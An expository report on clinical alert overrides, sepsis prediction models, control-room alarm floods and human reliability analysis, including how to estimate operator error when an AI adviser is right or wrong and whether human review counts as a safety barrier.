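| Learned distrust | People miss more true alerts after a run of false ones, even on a quiet shift |
| Good judgement | People dismiss false alerts but act on nearly all the true ones |

To tell them apart, a hospital would have to record how many alerts each person was handling, how many recent ones had been false, and whether each alert was right. An ordinary override log doesn't show whether an alert was right, so someone has to check what happened to the patient.

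### Judging whether an override was right

An alert can be right or wrong, and the doctor can accept or override it, which gives four outcomes. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, sorted 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital into these outcomes.

| | Doctor accepted | Doctor overrode |
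|---|---|---|
| Alert was right | 13 | 15 |
| Alert was wrong | 8 | 340 |

For six other wrong alerts, the reviewers couldn't decide whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

The doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, and 340 of those 355 overrides were appropriate. A high override rate can mean that the alerts are bad, so it is not evidence of danger in itself. The bigger worry is that the doctors overrode 15 of the 28 correct alerts.

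The results also don't show that the doctors were good at telling right alerts from wrong ones. The reviewers approved of 353 of the 382 responses, but a doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right 354 times. These figures don't describe the whole system, because Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode.

The reviewers were a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. They agreed on criteria for each kind of alert, then compared each alert with the patient's age, weight, laboratory results and other records. They judged cases separately before settling disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was modest, with kappa scores (0 is agreement by chance, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was appropriate.

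The reviewers also found that the hospital's log overstated how often doctors accepted alerts. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted because the doctor had changed or cancelled the order. But in at least 155 of these cases, a doctor ordered the same drug again within 48 hours, which the reviewers counted as an override.

Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected agreed much more closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. They often checked the doctor's stated reason, such as "will monitor", against guidelines. This makes agreement easier, but a doctor can select "will monitor" and then forget to monitor the patient. The share of overrides judged appropriate still ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies.

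Inappropriate overrides can be serious. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged that 68% of 496 overrides of drug interaction warnings were appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it probably isn't typical.

Findings from one hospital may not apply to another. Poly and colleagues found that most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate and suggested revising these alerts early. But *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that allergy alerts were among those that staff at two Saudi hospitals most often overrode wrongly. A hospital that switched off allergy alerts based on Poly's international average could harm its patients.

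An override can also be a sensible first step. Clinicians overrode 60% of the blood-pressure alerts in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, and their most common reason was that they were going to measure the pressure again.

### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have been quick to adopt software that predicts sepsis. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used patient record system. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an outside test, published in 2021, of the model's first version on almost 40,000 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those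 patients had sepsis.

Epic's sepsis model had learned to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it, so it helped little with the cases they missed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a sensitivity of 33% at the usual threshold. Nurses received a great many warnings from a system that missed two-thirds of the cases. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases.

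Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

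The number of false alerts depends heavily on how researchers count them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a sepsis prediction model on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted one score per stay, and 24 when they assessed the scores hour by hour. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences, because the software can flag the same patient repeatedly.

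Their results by age also show that alerts can be wrong more often in the group where the condition is more common. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet 14% of flagged older patients had it, compared with 23% of flagged younger ones. With the same threshold for everyone, the model flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis and fewer than 1% of the younger patients without it.

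A system with many false alerts can still help patients if checking them is quick and missing a case is deadly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis warning also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a trial at a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%.

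Evidence on deaths is encouraging but weaker. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites an analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which deaths were 19% lower with sepsis alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, with a system called TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they didn't. All of these patients had alerts, so the comparison can't show what effect the alerts had. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was more obvious and easier to treat.

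*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, compared wards before and after they introduced the AI. Among patients with sepsis, 6.7% died with the AI and 9.8% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 22% lower with the AI. But patients did not receive stronger antibiotics significantly sooner, so it is unclear how the alerts would have prevented these deaths.

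### Alarm floods in control rooms

Process plants have had this problem for longer than hospitals. A single fault can set off dozens of alarms within minutes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, cite two accidents. False alarms were common at BP's Texas City refinery, where explosions occurred in 2005, and overlapping displays hid critical alarms at the Buncefield oil depot in England.

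They then designed an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. One group had plain alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms coloured by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected the fault, predicted its consequences and suggested what to do. Each person dealt with two simpler faults and an overheating reactor that caused an alarm flood.

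*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that colouring the alarms by priority significantly reduced errors in the alarm flood but made little difference otherwise. The colouring did not reduce the number of alarms, so it probably helped by making the important ones easier to find. The AI helped people react to and recover from the simpler faults faster, but its only significant effect in the flood was that people acknowledged more alarms. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the evidence for the AI is weakest in a flood, when operators would most want its help.

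*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 47 participants in the same simulated plant, found that AI support improved performance and reduced workload. It reports better situational awareness in one place but warns of reduced awareness and over-reliance in another, so the effect of AI support on operators' understanding remains unsettled.

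### Staff who caught wrong scores

Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more likely to override a risk score when it was wrong. These staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has scored most cases from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, staff can decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

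For a time, a software fault fed wrong data into the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those that staff had seen. Staff declined to investigate 34% of all the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but 43% of those it had marked by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

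Staff could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still showed the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A nurse who receives a sepsis score based on 66 variables may have neither the time nor the experience to do a similar check.

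A "wrong" score here is one that differed from the score the tool should have displayed, which could itself have been wrong about the child. Staff still investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had mistakenly marked as mandatory, so they reduced the harm from the fault but did not eliminate it.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes later research in which the tool's recommendations were racially biased and staff reduced the bias by overriding them. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool was introduced. Both findings can be true if staff corrected enough of the tool's bias to keep overall disparities about the same.

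### Ways to reduce the load

Tiered systems make the most serious alerts more forceful. The three-level system in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. Much of this difference comes from the force of the alert, so it doesn't prove that staff judged the serious ones better. More than 52,000 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions, so the hospital could probably have moved most reminders to a list that staff consult when they want to.

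Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also removes some true ones. Each hospital needs to choose its own threshold, since the one at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one of Wong's sites to 37 at another. A hospital that copied the higher figure could miss many more patients than it expected. The validation studies can't show which threshold helps the most patients, because they measured the model's alerts but not how often nurses acted on them.

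About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in Ancker's study were repeats, so suppressing repeats is appealing. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first would substantially reduce their number but not make them more accurate. In an hourly analysis by Tuttle and colleagues, however, an eight-hour silence lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early alert that counted as false, and the silence then hid a later alert that would have counted as true. The calculation leaves out any benefit from a nurse watching the patient more closely after the first alert, so the real loss may be smaller. A safer rule would end the silence if the patient's score rose sharply.

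Grouping alarms by cause replaces dozens of messages with one, such as "cooling water has failed". The AI in the formaldehyde plant came close to this by naming the fault and its likely consequences. It reduced alarms during the simpler faults but not during the flood. But if two things fail at once, software that attributes every alarm to the first fault will hide the second.

### When AI filters the alerts

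AI can also decide which alerts people see. It might learn which warnings a doctor usually dismisses, or recognise that a patient has already taken a drug without a reaction. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that only single-site studies have so far shown such filters to be feasible. A filter may do better than a person, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's tests.

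However, a filter that learns from overrides also learns people's mistakes. The Seoul doctors overrode more than half of the correct alerts, and a filter trained on their behaviour could learn to hide such alerts from everyone. Developers should train the filter on reviewed cases, although these are much more expensive to collect.

A filter also creates a new hazard by making omission errors more likely. A nurse who receives a false alert can check the patient and dismiss it, but a nurse has nothing to notice or override when the filter suppresses an alert. Suppose a filter hides 80 of the 98 false alerts in the first example and 3 of the 16 true ones. The nurses now see 31 alerts, and 42% are true. They will probably override fewer of them, and the system will look much safer. But if they used to act on 12 of the true alerts, they must now act on at least 12 of the remaining 13 to help as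 many patients.

The hospital has to record every suppressed alert and check what happened to a random sample of the patients involved, because asking the nurses or studying overrides won't reveal the three hidden patients. At the rate in this example, a sample of 100 suppressed alerts would contain three or four true alerts.

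## Estimating human error when the operator has AI advice

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for engineers to measure from past records how often a plant's operators would misjudge one. Hospitals have enough data to do this for alerts, since they can review last year's and count how often nurses missed a true one. Nuclear engineers instead use human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for estimating the chance that a person will fail at a defined task. They combine the resulting human error probability with the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate the plant's overall risk.

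AI advice makes human error harder to estimate because the operator's chance of error depends on how often the advice is wrong and on whether the operator can tell when it is.

### From a task to a probability

Suppose a reactor has two steam generators, in which hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. A tube bursts in one of them and radioactive water leaks to the clean side. An operator has to work out which generator is leaking and close it off. An analysis of this task has six steps:

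1. Define the task, including what counts as success and how much time there is.
2. Identify how it can fail. The operator might not notice the leak, might choose the wrong generator, or might choose the right one and press the wrong button.
3. Assign a base probability to each failure, usually from a table.
4. Adjust it for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure, training and the quality of the displays.
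5. Allow for dependence between errors. A colleague who checks the choice may misread the same instrument.
6. Place the result in an event tree, a diagram that starts with an event such as the burst tube and branches at each later success or failure.

The analyst calculates the frequency of an accident by multiplying the frequency of the initial event by the probabilities along a path through the tree. Suppose a tube bursts once in 200 years of operation, the operator chooses the wrong generator 10% of the time, and the crew fails to correct the mistake in 20% of those cases. The frequency of an uncorrected mistake is 0.005 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. Halving the operator's error probability would halve that frequency.

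### How the main methods differ

Most HRA methods start from a standard probability of human error and adjust it for the context. They differ in how they define the unit of work and how much they leave to the analyst's judgement.

| Method | Starting point | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) | Small steps, such as reading a dial | Detailed tables of error rates, and five levels of dependence that later methods borrowed |
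| HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) | A few generic types of task | The analyst judges how strongly each bad condition applies |
| CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) | How much control people have over the situation, from "scrambled" to "strategic" | Context comes first, and the particular error second |
| ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) | Plant conditions that make a wrong action look right | Analysts search for unusual scenarios, and experts estimate the probabilities |
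| SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) | Diagnosis or action | Only two base rates and eight factors, so it is quick to use |
| IDHEAS-ECA (Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment) | Five functions, such as detecting and understanding | A separate estimate of the chance of running out of time |

THERP's main handbook dates from 1983 and covers the nuclear control rooms of that period. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) point out in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* that analysts still use its numbers, including in other industries and with newer technology. Many of SPAR-H's multipliers also come from THERP, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

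HEART shows how much can depend on one analyst's judgement. Its formula is

error probability = G × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

where G is the base probability for the type of task, E is the most that a bad condition can multiply it, and A is the share of that full effect, from 0 to 1, that the analyst thinks applies. HEART gives 0.003 for changing the state of a system by following a procedure. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and poor feedback by up to 4. An analyst who puts their shares at 0.4 and 0.5 gets multipliers of 5 and 2.5 and a result of about 0.04. A colleague who chooses the same task and conditions but puts both shares at 0.8 gets about 0.09.

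ATHEANA is the closest method to France's extension of STPA, since analysts use both to examine how an unsafe action could have seemed right to the operator. It would suit the Moscow landing, where the crew used high engine power because they believed the thrust reversers were open. An analyst would not have found that scenario in a table of error rates for moving a lever.

### A SPAR-H estimate, step by step

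SPAR-H has a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain that "diagnosis" covers all the thinking in a task, down to simply deciding to act, so analysts should rarely leave it out. The eight factors are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst chooses a level for each and multiplies:

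error probability = base probability × product of the multipliers

Suppose the operator at the leaking steam generator has barely enough time (a multiplier of 10), is under high stress (2) and has a poorly designed display (10). The estimate for the diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2.0, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

corrected probability = N × S ÷ (N × (S − 1) + 1)

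where N is the base probability and S is the product of the multipliers. Here it gives 2.0 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67. The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99, and however many bad conditions the analyst adds, the probability stays below 1.

Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to use the correction when the plain product exceeds 1. As a result, a task with a combined multiplier of 90 keeps its uncorrected estimate of 0.90, while a harder task with a multiplier of 200 gets a lower estimate of 0.67. Correcting every estimate would avoid this. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a plant shouldn't rely on an operator who, by either estimate, will probably fail.

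The choice of factors matters more, and Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice. If time pressure is the operator's only source of stress, the analyst should drop the stress multiplier, which lowers the corrected estimate from 0.67 to 0.50. Under the guidance, the analyst also judges time by the margin between the time available and the time the task needs, so 20 minutes may be generous for one diagnosis and barely adequate for another.

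The operator also has to carry out the decision. If D is the chance of a wrong diagnosis and A the chance of a wrong action, the chance of at least one error is D + A − D × A. When D is 0.67 and A is 0.001, the result is still about 0.67, so a better-labelled button would barely reduce the overall chance of error.

NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, sets out a newer method with a different way of combining conditions. It divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. For each function that the task requires, the analyst takes a base probability from three factors: how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is, and how complex the task is. Another 17 factors can then raise it:

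error probability = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

where each w is the weight of one factor and R, normally 1, allows for the chance that the crew will catch and correct the error. Because the effects add up instead of multiplying, a base of 0.01 with weights of 10, 2 and 10 would give 0.20. The comparison with SPAR-H is artificial, since the methods define their factors differently, but it shows that the rule for combining conditions can change an estimate threefold even when everyone agrees about the conditions.

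Analysts then combine the chance of a mental or physical error (Pc) with the chance that the task takes longer than the time available (Pt):

overall probability = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

If Pc is 0.05 and Pt is 0.02, the combined error probability is 0.069. Estimating Pc and Pt separately is useful when the operator has AI advice, because the advice could help the operator reach a diagnosis in time but also make the wrong diagnosis more likely.

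### Dependence between checkers

Plants often have a second person check a decision. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. But if the first operator misreads a display, a colleague looking at the same display is more likely than usual to misread it too.

THERP has five levels of dependence. In the formulas, k is the second person's error probability when working independently.

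| Dependence | Second person's error after a first error | With k = 0.1 | Both wrong, if the first error rate is also 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

Under high dependence, a checker with an error rate of 0.1 misses 55% of the first operator's errors, so the check roughly halves the number of errors instead of cutting it by 90%. For a very reliable checker, the level of dependence matters more than the checker's own error rate. Even under low dependence, a checker with an error rate of only 0.001 misses 5.1% of the first operator's errors.

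These formulas rest on little evidence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, observe that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park rewrite all five as one equation,

second error probability = a + (1 − a) × k

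where a is the degree of dependence, which is 5% for THERP's low level and 50% for its high one. They then estimated a from the errors of student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions it ranged from 20% to 100%, so the real degree of dependence may not fall neatly into five levels.

The estimates are preliminary and probably too high. Each came from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Yang and Park also took k from SPAR-H's value of 0.001, although the students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. In the pair with the lowest estimate, students failed the second action in one of the five trials (20%) in which they had failed the first. If they would also have failed it 20% of the time after succeeding at the first, there was no dependence.

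Whaley and colleagues disagree with routinely applying THERP's dependence levels to whole tasks. They argue that dependence between tasks comes from a shared mindset, such as a wrong belief about what is happening in the plant, and that new information can break it. When a second checker looks over the operator's shoulder, dependence is likely if the two know and trust each other and the checker doesn't have to fill in a form. That description also fits an operator who has come to trust an AI and glances at its diagnosis before approving it.

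Newer methods try to model the cause of the dependence. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, separate three cases. In the first, one action arises only after another has succeeded or failed. In the second, two actions share a cause, such as a confusing procedure, so a failure in one is evidence that the procedure is bad and that the other will fail too. In the third, a first failure makes the next task harder, for instance by leaving less time. Under NRC guidance for IDHEAS-ECA, analysts likewise ask how a first failure changes the conditions for the next action. Both approaches show a designer what to fix, which a rating of "high dependence" alone does not, but they require more probabilities as inputs.

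Analysts can also set a minimum for the combined probability of several failures. Four independent errors at 0.01 each would coincide once in 100 million attempts, and few people would believe a crew is that reliable.

### Why AI doesn't fit the existing categories

Skogstad and colleagues describe three difficulties in applying these methods to systems that contain AI: the methods have no suitable category for AI, AI changes the operator's tasks, and it indirectly affects people's reliability.

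An analyst could put AI under an existing factor. SPAR-H's interface factor covers the adequacy of software, and its training factor could cover whether the operator knows how to use the AI. Skogstad and colleagues mention that Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry, has a teamwork factor that might apply if people began to treat AI more like a person than like software. However, nobody set the values for any of these factors with AI in mind.

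A single factor also can't represent advice that is usually good and occasionally wrong. Suppose an operator's unaided error probability is SPAR-H's base of 0.01. An analyst who rates an AI adviser as a "good" interface halves this to 0.005. But suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. In those cases it is closer to a misleading instrument, for which SPAR-H multiplies the base by 50, giving 0.50. The overall error probability is then 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 0.03, which is six times the analyst's first estimate and three times the unaided error probability. SPAR-H's multiplier for misleading instruments may not suit wrong AI advice, but the analyst has to consider correct and incorrect advice separately.

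If the AI keeps learning, an analysis of how people work with it soon goes out of date, as Skogstad and colleagues note. A model that changes only through updates is easier to handle, because the plant can repeat the analysis before installing each one.

The operator's job also changes. Existing methods can deal with supervisors, but Skogstad and colleagues warn that analysts will easily be too optimistic about people who almost never act and must suddenly take over. They describe how an operator can gradually drop out of the loop as trust in the AI grows and understanding of the system declines, even though the design still depends on them. SPAR-H covers some of this under fitness for duty, which includes boredom. The analyst can rate the operator's fitness as degraded, which multiplies the error probability by five whether the operator has been watching for an hour or a year.

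Automation can also add work when time is short. Skogstad and colleagues cite the airline captain Chesley Sullenberger, who explained that a last-minute runway change now means resetting several systems, whereas a skilled pilot could once have worked it out faster alone. An analyst who assumed that automation always lowers workload would choose the wrong multiplier in such cases.

Indirect effects are the hardest to quantify. AI may reduce the number of staff, lower the status of a profession or change what people learn in training. Any of these could make errors more likely years later, but no table gives a multiplier for lost professional status. Skogstad and colleagues expect analysts to look for such effects when they gather qualitative information about the work. The report would then at least describe them, though perhaps without including them in the estimated error probability.

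Bye is more confident about the existing methods. He argues that the human role matters more than how engineers implement the technology, so HRA methods that start from the person can still analyse someone who works with AI. He doubts that AI will create new kinds of human failure beyond those that automation already creates. This is plausible for identifying what people may do wrong, such as missing a cue or misjudging a situation. It is less convincing for estimating how likely those errors are, since an operator may well misjudge a fluent explanation more often than a faulty gauge.

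Bye also asks whether engineers can analyse the AI by itself or should treat the operator and the AI as one system. Separate analysis works best for a confined AI with few inputs and outputs, such as a tank level controller. Engineers can test it thoroughly, and a backup system can limit the consequences if it fails. A language model that helps with diagnosis is harder to test. Bye contrasts an AI that answers correctly 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where acceptable failure rates are around one in a million.

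If SPAR-H's base rate of one error in a hundred diagnoses is roughly right, human diagnosis doesn't come near an error rate of one in a million either. Plants reach such rates by combining people with automatic protection. An adviser that is wrong 6% of the time could therefore still be useful, depending on how operators respond to its mistakes. Only an analysis of the operators and the adviser together can show whether it is.

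### Advice right or wrong, followed or rejected

The event tree for the steam generators can include the AI. Suppose it tells the operator which of the two is leaking. The tree first branches on whether the advice is right, then on whether the operator follows it. With only two generators, an operator who rejects wrong advice must choose the right one, so

error = q × f + (1 − q) × o

where q is the AI's error rate, f is the chance that the operator follows wrong advice, and o is the chance that the operator rejects right advice. The values below are illustrative.

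| Advice | Operator | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | Correct |
| Right | Rejects it | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | Error |
| Wrong | Follows it | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0200 | Error |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0300 | Correct |

The total error probability is 0.0675. SPAR-H's uncorrected error rate for a diagnosis with barely adequate time is 10%. If the operator would be wrong that often without advice, the AI prevents about a third of the errors.

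More than two-thirds of the remaining errors come from rejecting right advice, because right advice is so much more common. The AI alone would be wrong only 5% of the time, so in this example the operator makes the result worse. The operator improves on the AI only if

o < q × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − q)

which here means rejecting less than about 3% of right advice. If operators rejected more than about 8% of it, they would do worse than with no AI at all.

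If the AI is wrong 30% of the time in hard cases and the operator behaves as before, the combined error rate rises to 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155. This is now just over half the AI's own error rate. Whether the advice still helps depends on how often an unaided operator would be wrong in the same cases. The overall unaided rate of 0.10 is too low a benchmark if these cases are hard for people too.

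Operators may also find wrong advice harder to recognise in hard cases. If f rises to 0.8, the error becomes 0.275. An analyst who uses one average value of f for every case could therefore underestimate the risk in the accidents that matter most for plant safety.

An operator who follows wrong advice might have made the same error without it. Suppose a radiation sensor misleads in 5% of cases. When it does, the AI and an unaided operator are each wrong 60% of the time. Otherwise, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the operator 7%. Overall, the AI is wrong in about 5% of cases and the operator in about 10%. In the cases where the AI is wrong, the operator would make the same mistake 39% of the time without seeing the advice. The misleading sensor is an example of the shared cause that Cheng and colleagues describe. A second sensor of a different type might reduce these shared errors, but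 training against automation bias would not.

Most diagnoses have more than two possible answers, so an operator can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. If r is the chance of this, the formula gains a term:

error = q × f + q × (1 − f) × r + (1 − q) × o

With r at 0.3 and the other inputs at their original values, the error rises from 0.0675 to 0.0765. If the AI only flags problems, the analysis also needs a branch for when it raises no flag, since operators may take that as advice that nothing is wrong.

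### Whether the numbers are worth having

The formula can fairly be criticised for turning guesses into a figure that looks more precise than it is. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and continued reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. Even in IDHEAS-ECA, a well-funded method, NRC uses a placeholder weight of 1.1 where studies suggest that a condition does harm but give no numbers, and 1.2 where the numbers can't be converted into error rates. An earlier version of the method, described in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) for Nuclear Power Plant* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017), relied on probabilities estimated by a panel of experts.

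The older methods already had problems with computer displays before AI arrived. ONR's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that methods developed before such displays can be poor at estimating errors in using them. The report puts more weight on evidence that designers have looked for likely errors and minimised them.

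Installing an AI adviser in a plant involves assumptions about q, f and o, even if nobody writes them down. Once they are explicit, engineers can vary them and see which matter. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others keep their original values.

| Input | Range | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (q) | 0.01 to 0.20 | 5.4 to 12.0 |
| Following wrong advice (f) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 5.8 to 8.8 |
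| Rejecting right advice (o) | 0.01 to 0.15 | 3.0 to 16.3 |

A design team worried about automation bias might concentrate on f and overlook o, which has the largest effect here. In the hard cases, where the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the same range for f gives between 9.5 and 27.5 errors per 100, so f deserves more attention there. The two errors may also differ in how much harm they do or how easily the crew can correct them. These conclusions don't depend on the exact value of 0.0675, and an analyst would do better to report the range.

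The argument for explicit numbers fails if people forget that the numbers are assumptions. A developer who needs a result below 0.06 can get one by lowering f to 0.2, and a reader who sees only the total won't notice. Regulators could ask developers for the value of each input at which the AI stops being an improvement, and for evidence that the real value is on the safe side of that threshold.

To estimate f, a plant has to observe many cases of operators receiving wrong advice. Even with 50 cases and a true value of 0.4, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, collecting those 50 cases takes about 1,000 scenarios. Researchers could plant more errors, but operators who get wrong advice in half the scenarios will soon trust it less than they would at work. In Skitka's experiment on automation bias, students using a joystick followed about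 two-thirds of the wrong advice, but their behavior is a poor guide to that of a trained reactor crew.

Recent simulator work is on a much smaller scale than 1,000 scenarios per design. Yang and Park's data come from an Idaho National Laboratory programme that has tested 36 professional and 36 student operators on two simplified reactor simulators. They used the students' results because the professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator, which leaves the least data on the operators whose error rates matter most. The analysis also covers successive human actions and doesn't measure how people respond to AI advice.

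Methods adapted for automation also have gaps. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri applied Phoenix, a method that links crew failures to their causes, to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which a faulty sensor led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. They divided the crew's response into five tasks and estimated how conditions changed the probability of failure. For example, high stress and degraded attention raised the estimated probability of mishandling the control column from 0.00029 to 0.0008. The highest estimated probability of failure was for trimming the aircraft by hand, which the crew had failed to do.

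That match is weak support for the numbers, because Jafarli and Al-Douri knew how the flight had ended when they assessed the conditions. Skogstad and colleagues say more generally that including AI in an analysis is much easier in hindsight, when analysts know how every system behaved. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave defining how AI systems fail, and how often, to future work. That work would supply q in the event tree. To estimate f and o, a plant would still need to test its own crews in a simulator, with the AI version it plans to install and enough correct advice to keep their trust realistic.

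## Counting human oversight as a safety barrier

Finding out how a crew responds to wrong advice takes a simulator and a great many scenarios. Safety arguments for AI often skip this work and state that a system is safe because there is a human in the loop. They count the person as a barrier, a safeguard credited with stopping a hazard from becoming a loss. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

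1. The AI sometimes makes dangerous errors.
2. A person reviews its output.
3. The person can detect the errors.
4. The person has the time and authority to stop them.
5. The person's failures are independent of the AI's.
6. Therefore, the review makes the system safer.

The first premise is uncontroversial. The conclusion holds in a weak sense if the person catches even a few errors and causes none. But anyone who deploys a dangerous system because a person is watching it needs that person to reduce the risk substantially, which depends on the other four premises.

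### When a safeguard earns credit

Chemical engineers have rules for which safeguards count. In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often a particular accident would begin, then divide by a factor for each safeguard that could stop it. A safeguard that fails one time in ten counts as a factor of 10. Only an "independent protection layer" counts, which AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines as a device, system or action that can stop the accident without being impaired by the triggering event or any other safeguard. According to Primatech, a consultancy, a layer must at least be effective, independent and auditable, and the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another.

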